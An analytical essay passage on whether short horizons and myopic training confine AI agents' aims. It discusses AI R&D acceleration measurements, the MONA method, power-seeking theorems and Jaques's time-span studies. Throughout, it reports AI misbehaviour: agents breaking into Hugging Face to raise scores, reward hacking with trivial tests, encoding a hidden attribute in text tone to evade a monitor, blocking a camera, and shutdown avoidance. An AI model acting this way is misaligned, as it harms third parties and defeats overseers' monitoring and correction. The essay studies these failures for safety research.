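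This reply is sound, but a planner can sometimes replace a slow route with a fast one. Contributors to a software project usually earn trust over a long time, and the agent in AISI's test tried to manufacture it within days. It failed, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and the outcome depended on an alert person. A short deadline therefore makes slow schemes pointless, but theft, deception and intrusion remain available if they work quickly enough.

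A short horizon also removes a reason for restraint. In the repeated trade between the bakery and its wholesaler, cheating was the better choice when the future counted for little, because the punishment came later. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and in November California sued. The test runs were long over by then, so neither could affect the scores the agents were seeking. An agent whose objective covered the whole year and included harm to OpenAI would have had a reason to leave Hugging Face alone.

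## Fixed deadlines when AI speeds events up

A deadline that would have stopped the Code Red worm would hardly have limited Slammer, which spread much faster. Any deadline set in calendar time has this weakness. If AI speeds up research, trade or negotiation, more of each will happen in a month than happens now, and a deadline that confines an agent today may not confine it in a few years.

### Rounds per deadline

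A deadline restricts an agent by limiting how many rounds of action and response fit inside it. In one round, for example, the bakery manager offers the wholesaler a price and gets an answer. If a round takes τ days, a deadline of *H* days allows *H*/τ rounds. If rounds come *s* times faster, the same deadline allows *sH*/τ, so a designer who wants to keep the original number of rounds has to shorten the deadline to *H*/*s* days. With one round a day, a 30-day deadline allows 30 rounds. If AI agents take over the bargaining and rounds come ten times faster, it allows 300, and the designer has to cut it to three days to get back to 30.

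In the network models, an influence travels one link per step, so the number of steps before the deadline sets the radius of the possible footprint. On a square grid with one step a day, a one-month goal can affect the 1,861 nodes within 30 links. If events speed up tenfold, the radius grows to 300 links and the possible footprint to 180,601 nodes, 97 times as many. Discounting by calendar time also allows effects to spread further when events speed up. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the bound on distant effects falls to one per cent at 458 links if there is one step a day, and at 4,582 links if there are ten.

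### When part of the chain stays slow

In most chains of events, AI speeds up some steps more than others. Say the bakery needs 30 days to launch a new loaf. The manager spends 27 of them comparing recipes, suppliers and prices, and the bakers spend the other three on test batches. If AI does the manager's part ten times faster, that part takes 2.7 days, but the test batches still take three, so the whole launch takes 5.7 days and is only about 5.3 times faster.

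In general, if a share *p* of the time speeds up *s* times and the rest does not change, the whole speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a chain in which 90 per cent of the time speeds up.

| Speed-up of the fast 90% | Speed-up of the whole chain | Deadline that holds as many rounds as 30 days did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 16.5 days |
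| 10 times | 5.3 times | 5.7 days |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 3.3 days |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 3 days |

This correction works only if every useful route contains the slow part. A route that consists entirely of computer work runs ten times faster, and a 5.7-day deadline allows nearly twice as many rounds along it as a month used to. A planner will prefer that route, so the designer has to set the deadline by the fastest route that matters to the goal, not by the average.

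Extra copies of an agent don't shorten the slow part either. A hundred copies can propose a hundred recipes, and a large enough kitchen can test them all in the same three days. This makes it more likely that one recipe succeeds, but a second round that builds on the results still has to wait for them.

### The slow parts and what they hold back

Laboratory work delays any influence that depends on a new drug, material or crop, because cells need time to grow and patients need time to recover or relapse. Influence that depends on new factories, houses or power stations has to wait for them to be built. Notice periods, hearings and appeals slow courts in enforcing contracts and punishing wrongdoing. Changes that need a new government or council must wait for elections, which come on fixed dates. Human attention limits how quickly anyone can persuade people, get their approval or change their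 habits.

For a bakery with a one-month goal, the new housing, the rent dispute and the council election therefore stay out of reach even if AI becomes much faster. But prices, advertisements, online reviews and complaints to the delivery company could go through many more rounds in that month.

Slow institutions also delay checks on wrongdoing. If AI makes a fraud ten times quicker and the lawsuit still takes a year, more frauds will pay off before anyone can punish them. Human attention is under similar pressure at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint there. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, an automatic system that monitors the company's agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

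### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider how much AI could speed up technological progress. In their summary for Forethought, a research organisation, they estimate that AI would probably compress a century of progress, at the last century's rate, into ten years. They base this partly on the amount of thinking AI systems can do growing more than twentyfold a year, or more than 400-fold in two years.

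The estimate does not require AI to improve itself. According to the paper's announcement, it holds even if nobody adds more computing power and algorithms improve more slowly, but it applies only once AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers". If events sped up tenfold on average, a three-day deadline would be equivalent to a one-month deadline at the current pace.

Under Amdahl's law, even if AI made every step it can accelerate instantaneous, a chain of events would speed up tenfold only if the remaining steps took at most 10 per cent of the original time. If they took half, the chain could at most double in speed. However, the law treats progress as a single chain, and researchers can partly get round a slow experiment by running many experiments at once or using a simulation instead. A tenfold speedup is therefore more plausible in software and mathematics than in medicine.

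### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. They think most benefits and risks come from deployment, so the effects would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

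The main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, it had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from electric motors only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

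Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and they doubt that societies will, or should, allow a rapid increase in such experiments.

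The two forecasts overlap less than they seem to, because one is mainly about what researchers discover and the other about what people use. In a decade, researchers could produce a century's worth of inventions that most firms have yet to adopt. If so, a bakery's one-month takings would depend on few more things than they do now, but a one-month goal about scientific results would have a much wider footprint.

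Slow adoption protects a goal's surroundings only from influences that depend on people adopting something. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face without the company first buying a product or redesigning its offices. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is strong for influences that work through factories, hospitals and habits, but weaker for an agent that acts directly on systems already connected to the internet.

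### Measurements from 2026

Coding activity has grown very quickly. The Next Web reports that GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, received about a billion sets of changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the rate. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although The Decoder notes that the company considers that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

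In September, Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were running at any given time on its most-used internal platform. It had also analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If all of these came from that platform, each running agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, or some 32,000 in thirty days. Few of those decisions would have needed a response from anyone outside the company, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents interacted with the outside world.

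The effect on research was much smaller. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two, and called a higher figure plausible. In September, the company's document on its Opus 5.5 model estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

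METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data. Its main measurement, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall best guess was a doubling in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

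ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow this progress within a year, but acknowledged that it might have missed some. The finding covers only well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the finding.

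On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The company said it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the company's July models may already have crossed the threshold.

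Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Amdahl's law could reconcile this with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. If 55 per cent of the work ran 12 times faster and the rest did not change, the whole would run twice as fast. But the two figures have different baselines, since staff compared their work with what they would do without AI, and METR compared Anthropic with its own earlier pace. Such self-reports may also be too high. In an earlier survey, METR (2026) pointed out that people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

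The evidence therefore supports a doubling in one unusual field, where researchers can test most ideas on a computer. It doesn't show that courts, building sites or bakeries have sped up.

### Adjusting the deadline or slowing the rounds

A designer could shorten deadlines as the measured pace rises, but this requires a good measurement. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would turn a 30-day limit into one between 10 and 23 days, and METR's assessment took longer than even the longer of these.

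A designer can make each round take longer instead of shortening the deadline. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended 60 to 90 days. Even if training took no time, a chain of models that each help build the next could go through at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

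However, the wait applies only to the newest model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. He supposes that six more generations follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 84 days.

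Amodei has also suggested checkpoints. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a set level of capability could not advance until there was evidence that it had specific safety properties. The pause would last as long as it took to collect that evidence, however fast research was moving.

### Limits on steps, messages, contacts and irreversible actions

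A limit of 1,000 steps stays the same however fast an agent works, but on its own it allows slow routes that a calendar deadline would exclude. An agent can spend one step applying for planning permission, wait six months, and spend the next step acting on the decision. A designer can prevent this by stopping the agent after 1,000 steps or 30 days, whichever comes first. The score also has to count only results up to that point, because if the owner judges the results a year after the last step, the evaluation horizon is still a year.

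Steps also differ in size, because one step can start a program that makes a million changes or launch another agent with 1,000 steps of its own. If 30,000 agents each have 1,000 steps, they have 30 million steps in total.

Limiting messages to outsiders controls the number of rounds more directly, since an agent allowed ten messages can start at most ten exchanges. The designer also has to limit the number of recipients, or one message could go to a million people.

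One way to limit an agent's outside contacts is the cybersecurity principle of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It gives each program access only to what its task requires. An agent that can contact only five systems directly may still influence many more. If each system leads to ten new ones, 555 systems are within three links of the agent. A list of permitted contacts also leaves the footprint of the agent's goal unchanged, even though it narrows the agent's reach. If contacting a forbidden server could still raise its score, the agent has a reason to look for a way around the list.

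Designers can also let an agent act freely where people can undo the result, and require approval for payments, contracts, deletions and publications. Requiring approval for every action would be impractical. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that reviewers would approve actions without checking them, or that a less safe competitor would win. Even selective approval can be a lot of work. If a company's agents made a billion decisions a month, or about 32 million a day, and one in a thousand were irreversible, five-minute reviews would occupy about 336 people for eight hours a day.

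Whether people can undo an action also depends on how fast events move. The bakery can cancel a flour order until the mill dispatches it. If dispatch takes one hour instead of ten, the manager has a tenth of the time to notice a mistake. A compulsory one-day hold on orders would restore that time. When each order depends on the previous delivery, the hold would also limit the chain to 30 orders in a 30-day month, however fast the agent and the mill become.

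## Whether short-horizon training keeps an AI's aims confined

Limits on steps, contacts and payments restrict what an agent can do, but they leave it with reasons to look for a way around them. A designer could instead try to train an agent without such reasons by rewarding each action only for its results within a short window, which is called myopic training. If it works, it supports step 6 of the argument, the claim that a short-horizon goal gives a planner no reason to steer more of the world.

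### What an episode rewards

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one run of a task, such as a game of chess. The training program adds up the episode's rewards and adjusts the system so that actions leading to a high total become more likely. Suppose an AI system serves the bakery's customers and each episode ends at closing time. If the system insults a customer and she never returns, sales fall in later episodes. But the program scores each action using only the total from its own episode, so the later losses don't discourage the insult.

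Training can also score each action only by its immediate reward, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. This fully myopic training gives a system no reason to accept a loss now for a larger gain at the next step.

A reward that stops when the episode ends gives an AI no direct reason to care about later outcomes, but the trained AI may still care about them.

### Why far-sighted agents keep their options open

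*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by the best result an agent could get from its current state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

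In an invented example, a robot can either let its owner switch it off or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms. It can't stop in the corridor, but it can stay in any room for ever. Each of these five states, including being off, has a random reward that the robot earns at every step it spends there. If the robot maximises its long-run average reward, it avoids being switched off unless "off" has a higher reward than all three rooms, which means it avoids being switched off 75 per cent of the time. If it counts only the next step, it compares "off" with the corridor and avoids being switched off half the time, however many rooms there are. The probability that it avoids being switched off rises with the discount factor γ as 0.5 + 0.25γ, so it is 62.5 per cent at γ = 0.5.

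Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind. They take any reward function and consider every version made by shuffling its rewards among the states. At least as many versions favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. This holds at every discount factor if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, a hard condition to satisfy. For agents that maximise average reward, a similar result covers many more environments, including many where someone can switch the agent off.

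The proofs assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and perfectly optimal behaviour. They also weight all shuffled reward functions equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. The claim that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense is a conjecture in the paper. The theorems support a link between long horizons and a tendency to keep options open, but they don't show that every short horizon removes that tendency.

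### A short episode in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short episode with a physical barrier. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. A time limit ensures that every episode ends.

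Without the room, an agent with an internet connection could break into another computer and use what it found to raise its score before even a short episode ended, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026. The room prevents this, but if the episode had no limit, the agent could still persuade the operator to go out and install a program that gives it the maximum reward forever, then benefit when the operator returned. With both the room and the episode limit, the agent can affect the outside world only after it has received the last reward it cares about.

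However, the agent has to learn this for itself. It predicts rewards with a world-model, a program that fits its experience so far. One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory. They fit the data equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent using the second model might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number.

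Cohen and colleagues try to rule out such models by penalising the memory a model uses during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies the model's initial weight by a number β below 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. They assume that an accurate model needs more memory if it also tracks how events outside affect the reward during the episode. Given this assumption, they prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

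The proof is about a model and does not guarantee safe behaviour in the early episodes. The algorithm is also far from practical, since it would have to simulate the entire world under many different hypotheses. The evidence for the memory assumption is loose. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

The operator is still within the goal's causal footprint. An agent rewarded for solving a problem has a reason to give a convincing answer, which may not be correct. This agent can also affect the world outside the room, because the operator can leave and act on what the agent wrote.

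### Rewarding steps by their expected value

An agent that ignores the future is of little use for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that tries to avoid this problem. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action to maximise

r = r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results, and training never credits an action with later rewards. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer.

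MONA is intended to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Using the causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and its two current rewards, but no later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control the later ones too.

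The MONA paper compares ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When it had to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

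In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent relying on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The ordinary agent exceeded this by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but for an English applicant with the same figures it stressed how little income was left. A monitor for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its results.

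The third setting was a four-by-four grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Agents trained over longer horizons learned to do this, while fully myopic agents did not. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, the cheating appeared only at longer training horizons. Designers won't know how many steps the shortest harmful scheme needs, so they would have to guess and err toward a short horizon.

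These experiments were small. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to perform badly at first so that training had room to improve it. A fourth setting, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because even ordinary training did not produce stable collusion.

### What MONA costs

MONA agents can outperform their overseers, but they will not learn a brilliant strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. MONA also does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers to the tests. For these reasons, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and suggested better monitoring instead.

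The approval must also be independent of what actually happens. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on the success of the copy's decision. The agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned even though training was still myopic.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up the grid experiment. He reports, from data released with the original code, that ordinary training of a neural network ended with cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. But the approval in the MONA runs came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, and such a policy would not be available for a new problem.

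Heath replaced it with approval from classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. His best run showed no cheating but achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Longer training might improve the result, but it might also bring the cheating back, since an agent that usually fails at a task has little chance to cheat at it.

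### Learners that shift their own data

Even when every reward is immediate, other parts of the training process can favour actions for their later effects. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows the agent's reward at each step.

| Action now | Defected last step | Cooperated last step |
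|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, so a myopic agent should defect. But an agent that always defects earns −0.5 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

With a discount factor of 0, a standard learning algorithm defected as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. Learners in large populations often came to cooperate, even though the method compared them only by their reward at the latest step. A learner that had cooperated at the step before earned 0 or 0.5, while one that had defected earned −0.5 or −1, so the method tended to keep the cooperators.

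Cooperation also appeared without this selection. Q-learning, another myopic algorithm, estimates the average immediate reward of each action. It tended to try cooperating just after it had cooperated and defecting just after it had defected, so its reward estimate for cooperation could match its estimate for defection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers tried to remove the effect by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This usually reduced cooperation to near its original level, though it was still as high as 20 per cent in some small populations. The method did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the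 recommender's predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests more. When compared at equal accuracy, it changed users more than ordinary training only above 60 per cent accuracy.

Experiments therefore show the failure clearly, but only in simple simulations built to contain the opportunity. A similar failure can occur when companies choose between systems. If the bakery trains several assistants on each day's takings but keeps whichever one had the best year, it selects for effects that last all year. Myopic training can't confine an assistant's aims if the company decides which assistant to keep based on results over a longer period.

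### Goals that outlast the episode

A system might also acquire a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about outcomes that come too late to affect the training reward. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two ways this could happen. The system might develop the goal before it starts trying, for strategic reasons, to do well in training, or training might produce the goal because having it motivates the system to do well.

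A bakery assistant trained on daily takings might come to want the bakery to be popular. That goal isn't limited to today, but in most episodes it leads to the same actions as wanting high takings by closing time. Training can't distinguish between the two goals unless they lead to different rewards. Alternatively, an assistant that wants influence next year might see that good scores will get it deployed. It then has a reason to score well in every episode, so training could reinforce the long-term goal.

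The main argument against both possibilities is that training penalises a system whenever it gives up reward within the episode. An assistant that gives away bread to win customers for next year earns less today, and training makes that behaviour less likely. Designers can also use adversarial training, which creates situations that tempt the system to give up reward in this way and penalises it if it does. But this may fail if the system recognises the test, because its long-term goal gives it a reason to pass.

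Some evidence suggests that behaviour can extend beyond what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one small piece of text at a time but still produce coherent paragraphs. They also warn that if developers give a model a particular character, it may pursue reward hacks that reinforcement learning did not encourage. Neither point shows that training on short episodes creates goals about next year.

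The case for expecting beyond-episode goals therefore rests mainly on argument. *Scheming AIs* defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later. It estimates about a 25 per cent chance of this if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. This estimate is one author's judgement, and it is not the probability of a beyond-episode goal, since a system could have such a goal without scheming.

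### Rolling horizons and resources

An agent with a rolling horizon may accumulate resources without any goal about the distant future. Suppose that each morning an agent maximises the bakery's profit over the next thirty days, and that every £100 it spends on advertising brings back £102 within that time. The agent therefore has reason to buy advertising and to spend the proceeds on more. If it starts with £10,000 and reinvests everything for 120 rounds, or about ten years, it ends up with about £108,000 without ever looking more than thirty days ahead.

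Influence can grow in the same way. A large mailing list, or a supplier who owes the bakery a favour, is useful this month and will still be useful next month. Under a fixed deadline this growth stops, because on the last morning no investment can bring a return in time. Even if the next episode starts with whatever money remains, the agent in the earlier episode has no reason to save it.

A rolling horizon excludes plans that cost money for a year before they bring any benefit, but it allows long plans if each stage pays for itself within thirty days. Farquhar and colleagues note the same gap in their method. An agent looking *M* steps ahead can still carry out a scheme longer than *M* steps if the preparation happens to be rewarded within *M* steps. They think finding such a scheme by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one. They also construct a decision problem in which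 an agent looking one step ahead earns a total of 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted optimal agents might tend to accumulate short-term power, while far-sighted ones accumulate long-term power. The advertising example and the decision problem show what is possible in simple models, but they don't show how often a trained agent would find a profitable chain of short steps. Such chains seem likely to be common in business because money and reputation are useful for so many purposes.

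### Plans judged today about the distant future

An objective can also have a short evaluation horizon and still be about the distant future. Suppose the owner asks an AI system for a plan to maximise the bakery's profit over ten years, and scores the plan within an hour. The system's reward depends only on what the owner thinks of the text, so the objective's footprint is small. But if she is a good judge, the best-scoring plan will deal with the landlord, the planning committee and the rival down the road. If people then carry out the plan, it can affect all of them, even if the system did not aim for anyone to follow it.

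The judge may also be wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the system in a later episode for the best argument that a proposal will fail, so that people get better at judging proposals. They don't regard a misleading answer as an existential danger because the operator can discover the fault and try again. This reasoning is reasonable for a cure that fails in the laboratory, but less so for a plan that does lasting harm before anyone notices what is wrong with it.

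Better forecasts may not solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who scores the loan summaries using a prediction market, where traders bet on future results. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the cheating without understanding it. The example is hypothetical, but the experiment with the fixed copy of the model shows a similar failure. If the owner instead waits to score the plan by the profit it produces, the system has a ten-year goal again.

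The risk is greater if the system can carry out its own plan. If the owner scores each email or payment immediately by how much it seems to advance the ten-year plan, as an overseer would under MONA, the system has a reason to approach the planning committee today if she thinks that would help. The main safeguard is her ability to recognise a harmful step before approving it.

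## Time span and scope of responsibility in organisations

Employers also decide how long to wait before judging someone's work. The bakery's owner may check a new assistant every hour but leave the manager alone for a year. If people with longer horizons also have to deal with more of the world, their jobs would be some evidence for step 5 of the argument, that a long-horizon goal gives a planner reasons to steer more of the world. The psychoanalyst Elliott Jaques devised a way to measure a job's horizon. He claimed that longer horizons go with higher levels of work, and that at the highest levels events anywhere in the world can matter.

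### From pay disputes to a measure of time

In 1948 Jaques began working with the Glacier Metal Company, a British maker of metal parts. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Grossman and Baker, 1969), a field test of his method, reports that Glacier had repeated disputes over why some jobs paid more than others. The firm used job evaluation, in which assessors typically give each job points for skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and add them up. Jaques thought this too subjective and looked for something he could measure in days or months.

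Jaques divided each job into a prescribed part, which follows rules that a manager can check, and a discretionary part, which requires judgement. A manager can check whether a baker set the oven to 220 degrees, but the baker has to judge when the dough has risen enough. Jaques could not measure the amount of discretion directly, so he measured how long an employee could go on using slightly poor judgement before the manager would find out. He called this the time span of discretion. The idea reportedly came from a Glacier shop steward in a pub, according to GO Society's talk *Elliott Jacques in the Glacier Project*.

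### Measuring a machinist and a plant manager

To measure a job's time span, an analyst lists the job's assignments with the manager who gives them out. Each assignment needs a definite result and a date, such as "train four new operators by June" rather than "train new operators". The analyst then finds out how long each assignment could run before slightly poor work would show, and the longest of these periods is the job's time span. In 1964 Jaques simplified the method by using the manager's expected completion date for each assignment.

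Suppose a machinist receives one order at a time, each taking two hours, a day or three days, and an inspector checks each order when it is finished. If the machinist works a little too fast on a three-day order, the inspector finds the rough finish on the third day. The machinist's time span is therefore three days, even if he has done the same job for twenty years. If the inspector instead waits until the machinist has finished four three-day orders in a row, the time span rises to twelve days.

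Poor judgement can take much longer to show than a single task takes to do. In one of Jaques's examples, a manager expects a clerk to check 30 to 35 invoices a day. Laner and colleagues calculate that a clerk who checks only 28 or 29 is 10 to 20 invoices behind after two working weeks. The manager might need up to two more weeks to be sure that something is wrong. The clerk's time span is therefore about four weeks, although some invoices take only seconds to check.

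For a plant manager, Jaques found assignments of two, three and five years, which included installing new equipment and extending the plant. The longest assignment sets the time span, so this manager's is five years. Laner and colleagues found that assignments in the day-to-day running of a plant lasted a year and a half at most. The long projects take up little of the manager's time, so an interviewer could easily miss them and underestimate the time span by 70 per cent. Time span is therefore closer to an evaluation horizon than to the task lengths that METR measures, which are in hours of labour.

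### Seven levels of work

Jaques divided jobs into seven levels by time span. The table shows how Jaques, Clement and colleagues matched these levels to military commands in *Senior Leadership Performance Requirements at the Executive Level*, a 1986 report for the US Army.

| Level | Time span | Army equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 months | Enlisted soldiers |
| 2 | 3 months to 1 year | Company |
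| 3 | 1 to 2 years | Battalion |
| 4 | 2 to 5 years | Brigade |
| 5 | 5 to 10 years | Division |
| 6 | 10 to 20 years | Corps |
| 7 | Over 20 years | Major army command |

According to *Role Complexity and Task Complexity*, Jaques thought each level had to suit the complexity of its tasks. That complexity depends on how many variables the tasks involve and how varied, changeable and interconnected those variables are. In the simplest jobs, an employee balances speed against quality on a single task. Supervisors and managers have several assignments and must decide which to put first, while keeping their subordinates' work on schedule. At level 5, a general or senior manager runs a whole organisation, but a superior sets the conditions in which it operates.

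Jaques and colleagues describe work at the top two levels as "always international in scope". Political, economic, social or technological events anywhere in the world might affect it. Generals at these levels also have less control over the people they depend on. A corps commander may have allied troops who still answer to their own national commanders, so he has to persuade as well as give orders.

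The report draws on interviews with 68 senior army officers and officials. The highest-ranking generals were concerned with national and international politics, while those two ranks below thought more about running their organisations. Many generals at the rank in between described plans reaching 12 to 15 years ahead. *Senior Leadership in a Changing World Order* (Lucas and Markessini, 1993) reports interviews with 74 less senior generals, which again showed more complex demands at higher ranks, with some exceptions.

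Both sets of interviews were based on Jaques's theory, so they are weak tests of it. The table also shows what the theory implies for army ranks, not measurements of the longest assignment in each job. A general who commands allied troops has to deal with their governments now, whether or not he has a twenty-year plan.

### Time span and fair pay

The main statistical evidence is about pay. Jaques asked employees what pay would be fair for their work and found that people with similar time spans gave similar answers, even if their jobs were very different. *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography* (Craddock, 2014), compiled by a supporter of the theory, lists attempts to replicate this finding. The table gives the correlation between time span and the pay employees considered fair, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

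| Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 70 jobs at Glacier, from hourly workers to the general manager | 0.90 |
| 108 scientists, engineers and mathematicians at US Navy laboratories | 0.90 |
| 180 middle managers | 0.86 |
| 125 jobs in ten other British organisations | 0.84 |
| 185 employees below management level in eight British firms | 0.32 |
| 62 administrators in US state schools | 0.31 |

The best-known study is Richardson's, of 180 middle managers at the Honeywell Corporation. He published it in 1971 as *Fair Pay and Work*, when critics were complaining that the theory had no quantitative support. The square of his correlation is 0.74, so differences in time span account for about three-quarters of the variation in the pay these managers considered fair. In the last two samples, time span accounts for only about a tenth.

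A lower correlation is expected among employees below management level because their time spans differ less, but it also suggests that much of the high correlation in mixed samples comes from comparing people of very different seniority. Almost any measure of seniority would distinguish a machinist from a general manager. Craddock suspects that the school study misapplied the measure or that the schools were badly organised.

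The results also depend on the analysis. The figure of 0.84 for the ten British organisations comes from George Krimpas, who fitted a curve to the data. A later reanalysis gave 0.59, although it may have counted some jobs twice, and another gave 0.97.

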